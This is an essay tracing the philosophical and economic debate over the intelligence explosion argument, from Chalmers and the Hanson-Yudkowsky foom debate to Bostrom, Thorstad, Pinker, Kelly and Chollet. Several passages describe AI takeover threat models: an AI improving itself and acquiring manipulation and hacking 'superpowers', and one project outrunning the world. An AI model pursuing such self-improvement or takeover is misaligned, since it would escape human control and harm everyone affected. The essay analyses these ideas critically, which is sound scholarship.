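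Loose tracking can also be very slow. Suppose H gains one point each time G becomes ten times larger, and both start at 1. H then has no ceiling, so it tracks G loosely. But for H to reach 100, G has to grow by a factor of 10^99, which takes 2,392 generations at 10% a generation.

### Ten per cent of what?

The arithmetic assumes that "10% more programming ability" is meaningful. Chalmers had noticed the same difficulty with intelligence itself, since if the argument succeeds on one scale, it almost certainly fails on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. He answered that the scale has to fit the intuitive idea of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to be interesting.

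The same difficulty arises in Chalmers's version without intelligence. His formal definition accepts any numerical measure of a capacity that puts systems in the right order, though he adds that one might ask for more. The machines that stall at 1.21 could therefore be given new scores, with 1.1 for the first, 1.21 for the second, 1.331 for the third and so on. Their order would be the same, and G would grow by 10% a generation for ever, even though the machines themselves had not changed.

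Measuring H in units that nobody can relabel at will, such as the number of working vaccines a system can design in a year, protects the argument from this trick. Relabelling the programmers will not produce more vaccines, so on the new scale G explodes while H stays flat, and the third assumption fails. An explosion in G is therefore easy to produce on paper, and the argument depends mostly on the link between G and H.

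### Which abilities rise together

Chalmers sorted the ways an explosion could fail into three kinds. *Structural* obstacles prevent any capacity from amplifying itself, because humans are already near the upper limit, humans cannot build anything better than themselves, or returns diminish. *Correlation* obstacles allow some capacity to amplify itself but keep the capacities people care about from rising with it. *Manifestation* obstacles keep existing abilities from being used, because of a war, a shortage of resources, a ban, or machines that lack the motivation to create successors. He thought lack of motivation and deliberate prevention were the obstacles most likely to stop an explosion.

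Chalmers's restatement turns the objection that intelligence is not one thing into a question about correlation. His list of capacities that people care about includes doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. Most of these do not amplify themselves. Being good at taking over the world, for example, does not by itself make a system good at building systems that are better at it. Such a capacity can explode only if it correlates with one that does amplify itself, and whether it does has to be settled separately for each capacity. Chalmers found the correlation more plausible for science than for happiness, and called the general question "a substantive open question".

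Chalmers noted that the correlations among human test scores are of limited help here. People have similar brain structures, a childhood and usually some schooling. Any of these might explain the correlations, and a program built to write programs has none of them.

He offered two ways to make the assumption easier to satisfy. The correlations need not hold in every possible machine, only in one type that can keep producing more of its own type. And G need not bring H directly, as long as it brings the ability to create systems with H. An excellent programmer who is a poor diplomat, for example, may still be able to build a system that is good at diplomacy. Good's definition had obscured this premise that good enough designers can build the other skills into what they design.

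The second move is the stronger of the two, and it applies to the machine in the earlier example, which scored nine for programming and two for persuasion. But it requires the designer to want to build the diplomat, so a failure of motivation can now block H as well as G. The designer also needs some way to tell a good diplomat from a bad one. It can run tests on programs, but testing diplomacy means dealing with people, who respond at their own speed and might notice that they are being tested. Whether design skill can overcome this difficulty is also a factual question, and Chalmers only suspected that there would be enough correlation to make an explosion interesting.

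### The symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to the article. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly endorsed a singularity, about eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and about seven that were outright sceptical. He thought only three of those seven engaged with his arguments in detail.

Francis Heylighen, who works in cybernetics, argued that intelligence depends on a body and constant interaction with the world, and that it is spread across people and their tools. He argued that a computer designing computers in isolation would therefore not get far. Chalmers answered that if bodies and surroundings matter, engineers can supply them, by giving the AI a robot body among other intelligent systems or by simulating a brain along with its physical and cultural environment. That would take more computing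 power, but his timeline already allowed centuries for development.

This is a fair answer to the point about bodies, but a weaker one to the point that intelligence is spread out. If AI systems are designed by a whole laboratory, including its staff, software, suppliers and libraries, then G belongs to the laboratory, and a better program raises G only as far as the rest of the laboratory allows. The G and H argument can still treat the whole laboratory as the system, but the laboratory's G might rise much more slowly than the ability of any program inside it, and the people in it could still object.

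Hanson argued almost the opposite, that the conclusion was too weak to matter because intelligence is growing anyway. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, and culture develops as well. Chalmers replied that at that rate IQ would rise 90 points in 300 years, which might bring humans to AI+ levels but would produce nothing like the gap between a person and a mouse.

Hutter, one of the four enthusiasts, asked what an intelligence explosion would look like. He argued that if everything in a simulated world ran a thousand times faster, the clocks would speed up too, and nobody inside would notice. He also found it hard to separate speed from intelligence. Chalmers agreed that the boundary is hard to draw, and had himself imagined a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years. He suggested distinguishing faster hardware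 from better algorithms, then stipulating which counts as more intelligence. He thought an explosion would probably still be noticeable from inside, because some processes would not speed up.

That concession fits the approach of his third section well. Once the meaning of "intelligence" is a matter for stipulation, the useful question is what the system can do. He answered Dennett's worry about human-centred measures similarly, saying that such a measure at least captures something humans care about, which is the role he had given to H.

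The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit, as in the table's middle column. Chalmers replied that he had defined each new machine as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. This definition rules out shrinking gains, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can build the next machine, and Chalmers accepted that this was the real issue. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that the success of his arguments depended largely on it.

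Chalmers reported a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. A superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, yet nobody expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers thought the parody fails because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the capacity of the human brain probably sets a limit. Machines may escape that limit, but anyone arguing for an intelligence explosion has to show that they do.

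### Thorstad on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gave the intelligence explosion argument the scrutiny that Chalmers had found lacking. He challenged the assumption that growth would continue, and deliberately left aside the objection that general intelligence is a confused idea. He took such worries seriously but thought them controversial, and noted that Chalmers might be able to do without the concept.

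Part of Thorstad's paper examines the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had argued that a fairly small difference in design ability, between Alan Turing and an average person, was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replied that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. It is also weak evidence about G, because Turing's computers were not obviously able to design anything.

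That criticism seems decisive against the example. Thorstad's positive case is that growth claims this extraordinary need extraordinary evidence, and that several things usually slow growth down:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** Between 1971 and 2014, the research productivity behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, fell eighteen-fold.
- **Bottlenecks.** If nine-tenths of a process can be made instantaneous and the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole runs only ten times faster.
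- **Physical limits.** Chips overheat, factories cost billions, and transistors are approaching the size of atoms.
- **Weak returns to computing power.** Exponential increases in computing have brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

The bottleneck argument is a precise form of the claim that there is no single thing to improve, and it applies to G as much as to intelligence. The evidence on returns is harder to interpret. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to expected results of about ten to one, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether the gains count as linear depends on the scale, which is the problem Chalmers had raised about his own argument.

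The semiconductor figures can also support either side. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold, yet chips kept improving because companies put in far more research. In an intelligence explosion, the AI systems would supply the extra research themselves. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work. If the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last and the improved systems do twice as much work a month, it arrives in three-quarters of the time. If it takes three times as much work, it takes longer to arrive than the last one did. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds the condition that a shortage of computing power for experiments must not hold up the extra research. Thorstad is right that nobody can assume the systems' research capacity will grow faster than the work each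 improvement requires, but a general tendency for ideas to get harder to find does not show that it will grow more slowly.

*Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, answered the recent sceptics. Its hypothesis is about rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research, so it doesn't mention general intelligence. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguished a weak version from a strong one, and argued that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. For the strong version, they offered evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when rapid growth would occur.

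The objection about separate abilities came up again anyway. A reader of *Rebooting the Singularity* on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the assumption that doubling the computing power doubles the number of AI researchers, because copies of one system all have the same ideas and blind spots. Kirk-Giannini asked the reader to imagine duplicating a talented engineer, Ava. The copies could retrain and develop ideas of their own, whereas a company that keeps hiring humans has to settle for weaker candidates. The reader agreed that a few Avas would be worth having, but thought a company made up entirely of them would be prone to groupthink. If research needs a mixture of minds, then research ability is not a single quantity, and a model that treats it as one will overstate the growth.

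### Which version people cited

Later writers mostly repeated the argument that Chalmers had tried to replace. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, summarised it in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) and again in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), both times stating the proportionality thesis in terms of intelligence and leaving out G and H. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near*, used Chalmers as an example of confusing intelligence at a task with the capability to improve that intelligence, although the third section of Chalmers's article distinguishes the two.

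*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) does not name Chalmers among its sources for the intelligence explosion, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) credits the early theory to Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Thorstad acknowledged Chalmers's restatement, but only in a footnote and in one paragraph on the Turing example. Chalmers himself did little to promote it. In his 2012 reply, he set out the argument again using AI, AI+ and AI++, and he did not return to G and H when discussing the explosion.

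The question Chalmers separated out is still open, even though AI research done by AI is now a concrete candidate for G. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, leaves for future research whether gains from self-improvement compound across generations and whether advances in AI research carry over to broader abilities. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to treating even research ability as one number, because the standard economic model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's best-known researchers. The paper therefore separates how many research tasks AI can do from how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

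## 2011 to 2014: Hanson and Bostrom on whether one project could outrun the world

Chalmers left open whether the abilities people care about would rise along with an ability that improves itself. Robin Hanson, the economist who had criticised Yudkowsky's use of "efficient", thought the history of innovation made it unlikely that anyone could raise them all quickly. For Hanson, "intelligence" is just the ability to do mental tasks, "averaged over many tasks". Brains and software both do these tasks by combining many specialised modules. Making a system broadly more intelligent means improving thousands of modules, and he saw no plausible way for one small project to do that faster than everyone else put together.

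Hanson granted far more than most critics did. He expected machines eventually to beat people at nearly every mental task, and in 2017 he estimated that an economy run by AI might double every month, compared with about every fifteen years now. He doubted only what he called a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources starts out weaker than a single person and within weeks is able to take over the world. *Our Future*, a collection by Arjun Panickssery, reprints many of Hanson's blog posts making this case.

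### Engelbart's head start

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about local explosions in late 2008 on the blog they then shared. They used "foom" to mean a sudden explosion, and Yudkowsky's institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks investors to fund a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He then described Douglas Engelbart, who had come closest to trying this. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He was one of the few people who understood so early what computers could do, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed.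 Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought a computer mouse was the wrong comparison because it doesn't change its user's brain, while an AI that rewrites its own code improves the thing that does the inventing. His main evidence that such changes matter came from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and have broadly similar brain anatomy, yet humans dominate the planet. He wrote that this "lightly suggests" general intelligence has a threshold past which a few last changes make a mind far more powerful. Hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas an AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

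Hanson attributed the same history to culture. Sharing knowledge brings a species little benefit until it gets good enough at it, and then knowledge accumulates. Chimpanzees couldn't catch up with humans because useful genes don't cross between species, but farmers and factory owners could copy their neighbours, so being first brought a smaller advantage. The evolutionary record is a single case and fits both accounts, so it can't show which one applies to AI. That depends on whether rivals could copy an AI's improvements.

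Yudkowsky thought AI projects mostly couldn't use each other's advances. In 2008, people writing a new AI program could get data for it but not ready-made knowledge from another program, because the designs were too different. He expected an AI's improvements, and the further gains built on them, to stay within the project that made them.

He also agreed with Hanson that the brain has many specialised parts, but drew the opposite conclusion. A human skill such as biology research draws on a whole economy of these parts, so a machine that did the research the way people do would have most of what it needs to learn other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can probably make light bulbs. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects only narrow machines, but it doesn't show that one team could build all the parts in a weekend.

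According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10%.

### A theory of betterness

Hanson's post *The Betterness Explosion* (2011) parodies the argument for an intelligence explosion. Someone discovers a theory of betterness and uses it to become better at everything, including devising theories of betterness. After a few rounds, he is so good at business, politics and war that he can rule the world. Nobody worries about this, because nobody thinks "betterness" is a thing that a theory could explain. Hanson argued that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" in much the same way, as a name for having many useful capabilities.

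Hanson allowed one exception, which is that if a drug has left someone barely able to think, removing it improves many abilities at once. This exception matters more than he suggested because, as with Thomson's thousand skills, one change can improve every module at once if they all depend on a shared input, such as processor speed. Hanson's argument therefore holds only if shared inputs are few or already close to their limits.

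Later that month, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street. Hanson said afterwards that the key issue was "how chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Yudkowsky offered the common factor in IQ scores as one reason to expect powerful insights. Hanson replied that the correlations between scores might come from people choosing partners like themselves, from tasks that draw on one another, or from some general resource in brain chemistry. Elsewhere he noted, as Thomson had, that independent modules would produce a common factor too. But his brain-chemistry suggestion fits poorly with the rest of his case, because a general resource is a single thing that someone could improve.

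Hanson's better evidence came from economics, where studies of innovation find that many small improvements produce most of the value. He predicted that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources" and only slightly to their architecture. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. Hanson didn't make much of the shift, since contrarians usually gain votes in such debates.

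### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, put the argument in economic terms by asking how much further improvement an AI gets when it reinvests its thinking in better hardware or algorithms. He called the answer k, by analogy with a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. For this analysis he set aside his own definition of intelligence, efficient cross-domain optimization, because it might not suit the subject and doesn't correspond directly to much that historians can observe.

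- **k below 1.** Improvement fizzles out. Suppose the return on an amount of work is its natural logarithm. Then 1,000 units of work return 6.908 units, and adding those to the original 1,000 raises the return only to 6.915.
- **k slightly above 1.** Growth is roughly exponential, as in today's economy but perhaps faster, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of it. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.
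- **k far above 1.** An AI reinvests its gains so quickly that it leaves everyone behind.

This version of the argument does not depend on intelligence being a single thing, because both a mind made of a thousand modules and a mind with one general ability have a k. Hanson's point about modules becomes a reason to expect a low k. But k is only a metaphor here, because nobody knew how to measure it for an AI, and Yudkowsky did not expect precise calculations.

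Yudkowsky devoted a separate section of the paper to whether an explosion would be local or spread across the world, which he called a key part of his debate with Hanson. He approached the question through the sharing of knowledge, writing that China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3% because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. He still expected a local explosion, mainly because he expected high returns, but wrote that he respected Hanson's argument that AI designs might not stay incompatible. The section is direct evidence that Hanson's criticism affected the case for AI risk, because Yudkowsky kept his conclusion but treated locality as a separate premise that he had to defend.

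He also thought humans would be in trouble either way. If thousands of AI systems traded improvements, people still couldn't install them in their own brains. They would be like a country in which nobody can invest. Hanson's argument about modules doesn't address this, because it is about which machines get ahead, and people could fall behind all of them.

### Bostrom's forms and superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a much wider public in *Superintelligence* (2014). He did not treat intelligence as entirely uniform. As a reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 5*, explains, he distinguished three forms of superintelligence:

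- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, but faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks that can be split up.
- **Quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all.

Bostrom said that the forms differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each is good at. The guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would save only a little time. But Bostrom gave the forms the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually create the others.

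Bostrom treated skills in a similar way. The book lists six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system might have some and lack others. In his takeover scenario, however, an AI that can improve its own intelligence uses that ability to develop the other five.

In both lists, Bostrom accepts that intelligence has several parts and relies on self-improvement to supply any that are missing. Chalmers had argued the same way with the programmer who builds a diplomat. Like Chalmers's example, Bostrom's lists don't show how the system would test the skills it lacks.

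To describe how fast an AI system might improve, Bostrom drew its capability as a single rising line. The line passes the level of one human, then a "crossover" where the system drives most of its own improvement, then the level of humanity as a whole. He defined the rate of improvement as the design effort going into the system divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. He thought the rise was more likely to take minutes to years than decades. Nations had built nuclear weapons and rockets years apart, so the first project might finish before a second started.

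### The blacksmith

Hanson reviewed Bostrom's book in July 2014 in *I Still Don't Get Foom*. He noticed that its graph shows flat lines for one human and for all humanity, although "one human" is supposed to include the tools people can buy. The rest of the world apparently stops improving its software while the project advances rapidly. Hanson asked what would give one small project such an advantage when everyone else is already trying hard to innovate. If better software makes it easier to write better software, that helps the project's competitors too.

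Hanson compared the idea that one project could outrun the world to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. Told that "industry" was coming, a powerful thing involving iron and coal, this person might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry by himself. But industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson wrote that intelligence is likewise a name for having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". He added that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

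According to Hanson, Bostrom hardly mentioned the problem in 300 pages, and gave factors that might make foom more or less likely without arguing that people should expect it. Bostrom did discuss gaps between rival projects, which are relevant to the problem. But those gaps don't explain how one project could improve thousands of modules, so he mostly avoided the objection on that point.

### A six-month lead

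Hanson's review underestimates how much a small lead can matter if growth is fast enough. Suppose two projects improve identically, but one is six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. But if the rate of improvement rises with the square of capability, the leader's capability might approach infinity at year ten, when its rival is still six months from doing the same.

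| Years elapsed | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 1.05 times |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.5 times |
| 9.9 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 times |
| 9.99 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 times |

The leader in this example has a head start but no secret architecture. Hanson could reply that the example assumes each project relies on its own improvements. If most improvements come from outside the projects and everyone can buy them, the rival catches up, as China did.

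In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) warns that self-improving AI could widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. He also shows that growth to infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent models imply, because the time each round of improvement takes has to shrink rapidly towards zero. Capability can grow faster than exponentially indefinitely without reaching infinity in a finite time. In 2008, Yudkowsky had said that self-improvement should either peter out or explode, since anything in between would need an exactly right law of diminishing returns. Ord points out that how narrow this middle ground looks depends largely on the formula one assumes.

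Recent models also avoid Hanson's complaint about modules, because many of them measure how efficiently AI uses computing power, not how intelligent it is. Halving the computing power an AI needs doubles the work it can do in every field where it is already useful. Efficiency is therefore a single thing to improve, though doing so may take many separate discoveries. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that researchers still need a model of an actual intelligence explosion.

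### The move to gradual takeoff

By 2018, some of the people most worried about AI no longer expected a sudden takeoff. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, expected dramatic acceleration but no sudden jump. He argued that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts his view with those of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and with the view that bottlenecks will limit progress.

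This resembles what Hanson had been saying for a decade, but direct evidence that he caused the change is lacking, and progress in machine learning had meanwhile given everyone other reasons to reconsider. His opponents certainly read him. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, called him one of the best-informed critics and reprinted fifteen of his reasons against a local explosion, but agreed with a reader that Hanson's assertions were much stronger than the studies he cited.

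AI researchers in general do not seem to have changed their minds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares three rounds of a survey going back to 2016. In each round, the median respondent put the chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct at 41–60%, and gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of matching them.

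Christiano and Hanson also drew different conclusions from gradual progress. Hanson wrote in 2017 that without foom, most failures of control would mainly hurt the people who deploy or rely on the systems, so society had little reason to work on the problem yet. Christiano was still worried about control, even though he didn't expect a sudden takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories before it has much effect on the economy, so even gradual progress may not give outsiders much warning.

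### What large models changed

Since 2020, large general-purpose models have counted against parts of both positions. Developers train a fairly simple architecture on an enormous amount of data instead of building skills module by module, and one training run produces abilities in programming, translation, mathematics and much else. More data and computing power have improved many of these abilities together. This seriously weakens the claim that there is no one place to improve intelligence. Hanson's guess in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries" also looks far too slow.

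Hanson was right in 2011 that content and computing power would matter most. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI advancing by rewriting its own code, perhaps with a small team behind it, but progress came from large organisations spending heavily on hardware and data. Many of the leading models also share a basic design, so ideas have moved between companies more easily than Yudkowsky expected. In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson conceded that the new systems suggested a "substantial influence of architecture", but observed that the best were not much better than the second and third best.

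Hanson also wrote in 2022 that these systems had done "basically zero" self-improvement. That is no longer true. Ord describes how AI now helps to write the code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them. Hanson therefore observed a close race before the conditions existed under which a small lead might grow.

In 2023, Hanson restated his case, arguing that three things are rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A reader of *What are reasonable AI fears*, a forum post about his essay, replied that the first two go together, because an AI able to improve itself would also advance quickly. With a one-in-ten chance for each, all three would occur together one time in a thousand if they were independent, but one time in a hundred if the first two always came together.

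## 2015 to 2019: Pinker, Kelly and Chollet take the objection to the public

Hanson argued mainly with people who already took an intelligence explosion seriously. After Bostrom's book, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates warned the public about superintelligence, and several well-known sceptics answered them publicly. The psychologist Steven Pinker described intelligence as a collection of specialised devices. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has too many dimensions for "smarter than humans" to mean anything. The AI researcher François Chollet denied that general intelligence exists at all.

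### Pinker's gadgets

Pinker made his case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which Popular Science adapted as *We're told to fear robots*. He thought people who fear AI imagine intelligence as a "wish-granting potion". They reason that humans have more of it than animals and have used it to domesticate or exterminate them, so a machine with still more of it will do the same to us.

Pinker saw two mistakes in this. One is to confuse intelligence with motivation, the point behind the title of his earlier essay *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. He argued that humans like to dominate rivals because natural selection is competitive, and that a designed machine need not have that desire.

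The other mistake is to treat intelligence as "a boundless continuum of potency" that can solve any problem. Pinker called intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", software modules that each contain knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in certain domains. People have gadgets for finding food and charming mates. Computers may have some of these but not others, and may have some that people lack, such as one for simulating the climate. On this view, asking when AI will "exceed human-level intelligence" makes no sense.

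Even if intelligence is a contraption of gadgets, an AI could have a better gadget for everything people do. Pinker's evidence against this came mostly from the AI systems of the time. He called each one an "idiot savant", and cited a captioning program that described an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), although DeepMind and OpenAI both had that aim. This part of his case is weaker now, since a single training run gives a model many different skills. Models still make strange mistakes, but these are weak evidence for his view. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects ranking minds on a single line, as Pinker does, yet argues that a system can fail at seemingly obvious tasks and still have outstanding general intelligence.

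Pinker also dismissed the fear that an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town. He argued that weighing conflicting goals "*is* intelligence", so a brilliant system wouldn't make that mistake. This seems inconsistent with his own point that motivation is separate from intelligence. If it is, a system can understand that people don't want the town flooded and still not care.

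### Kelly's ladder

Kelly published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* in April 2017. He objected to Bostrom's graph of intelligence as a single rising line, which he compared to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. If intelligence had one dimension, we should be able to put a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus in the correct order, and no scientific evidence supports any such order. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. Kelly made five claims:

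- Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.
- Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and neither will AIs.
- Cost will limit the emulation of human thinking in other materials.
- Intelligence cannot expand without limit in any dimension.
- Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that superintelligence could exist even if all five claims were true, because it only has to outperform people. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league centre fielder plays the position better than Felten because they are far better at every one of those skills. Kelly's inference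 from "many dimensions" to "meaningless" therefore fails, as it does for the machine that scores 9, 8 and 7 against a human's 5, 5 and 5.

Felten conceded that he had no informed opinion on whether human intelligence has one dimension or many, and he thought the question was open for machines. If machine intelligence does have many dimensions, he expected machines to overtake people gradually, in one skill after another. A reader added that nobody can list the skills intelligence requires, though everyone knows which ones are needed to play centre field. The lack of a list makes it harder to tell when a machine has overtaken us at everything, but it doesn't stop a machine from doing so.

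Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, answered both Kelly and Pinker in *Human Compatible* (2019). *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, a review in Physics Today, describes how his chapter on the debate starts with an easy target, the argument that superhuman AI is nothing to fear because calculators and horses haven't taken over the world. In reply to Kelly, Russell pointed out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would then be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans still have power over them. Russell nevertheless accepted Kelly's premise that intelligence is not one thing. He wrote elsewhere in the book that it makes no sense to call Google's search engine more or less intelligent than the Go program AlphaGo, and that an IQ race between humans and machines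 is a misleading picture of the future.

Kelly's second claim is harder to answer because it gives a reason why no machine would be ahead on every dimension. He argued that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. This may well be true of the best possible machines. But the human brain faces trade-offs too, and it has to run on very little energy and fit through the birth canal. A machine could lose to a specialist program at every task and still beat every human at all of them. It could also use the specialist programs, as people use calculators.

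Kelly did not rule out an intelligence explosion. He listed 26 possible kinds of mind, including one "capable of creating a greater mind that can create a yet greater mind", which is Good's ultraintelligent machine. He put the chance of a superhuman AI takeover above zero and compared it to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but shouldn't govern policy. He called the concept meaningless near the start of his essay and improbable at the end, but a meaningless idea can't be improbable.

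### Every rule is right half the time

Chollet, who created the widely used AI software library Keras, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in late 2017. He wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and cited the no-free-lunch theorem as proof. The theorem states that no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems.

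There are eight sequences of three binary digits: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. A predictor sees the first two digits of a sequence and has to guess the third. It could repeat the second digit, switch to the opposite digit, or always guess 1. Each of these rules is right for four of the eight sequences. If all eight are equally likely, a cleverer rule can't do better, because 0 and 1 are equally likely to follow any first two digits.

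Now suppose the world has a pattern in which 000 and 111 each turn up a quarter of the time and the other six sequences make up the remaining half.

| Rule | Correct if all sequences are equally likely | Correct if 000 and 111 are common |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last digit | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Switch to the opposite digit | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Always guess 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The theorem is true, but it averages over worlds in which the past is no guide to the future, and our world isn't one of them. Yudkowsky made this argument at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He also quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called it "not a promising sign" when someone cites the theorem to show the limits of AI.

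### From a fixed guess to Laplace's rule

Yudkowsky then tried to show what "more general" could mean, using four ways to predict the flips of a coin that may be biased:

- **A fixed guess** always gives heads a 73% chance. Nothing beats it if the coin does land heads 73% of the time, but it never learns, so it is hopeless for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.
- **Laplace's rule of succession** starts with no opinion. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1) / (M + N + 2) of being heads. After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. Within a couple of hundred flips it does about as well as the fixed guess on the 73% coin, and it can learn the 7% coin too.
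- **A human** also notices order. After heads, tails, tails, three times over, Laplace's rule has counted three heads and six tails and gives heads a chance of 4/11, or 36%. A person sees the pattern and is nearly certain of heads.
- **Solomonoff induction** is an idealised method that considers every pattern a computer program can generate and gives more weight to shorter programs, much as Legg and Hutter did. No real computer could run it.

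Each method works in a wider range of the worlds we might plausibly live in than the one before. Yudkowsky argued that humans are likewise more general than octopuses, since only humans have walked on the Moon. He granted that humans are not absolutely general, because they would fail in a universe where past observations were no guide to the future.

This answers the argument from the theorem, but a mind can rank higher in the ordering without being better at everything. The fixed guess still predicts slightly better than Laplace's rule when the coin's bias matches the guess, and an octopus is better at controlling eight arms. The order also depends on which patterns the world contains, as Hibbard had found for measures of intelligence in general. Yudkowsky called his ordering "informal" and claimed it only for large enough differences. That is enough for the risk argument, which concerns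 machines that would be far ahead.

### The brain in a jar

Chollet's essay also made an argument that did not depend on the theorem. He thought that people who expect an intelligence explosion picture intelligence as a "brain in jar", when it is part of a system that includes a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild never fully acquire language, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known one small language and no writing. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Mind Matters (2018) quoted with approval his claim that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than its own.

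Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, perhaps over centuries. But he denied that such an AI could then design something better than itself, saying it could do so "no more than any of us can". He was therefore objecting to the step in Good's argument where one machine takes over the design work.

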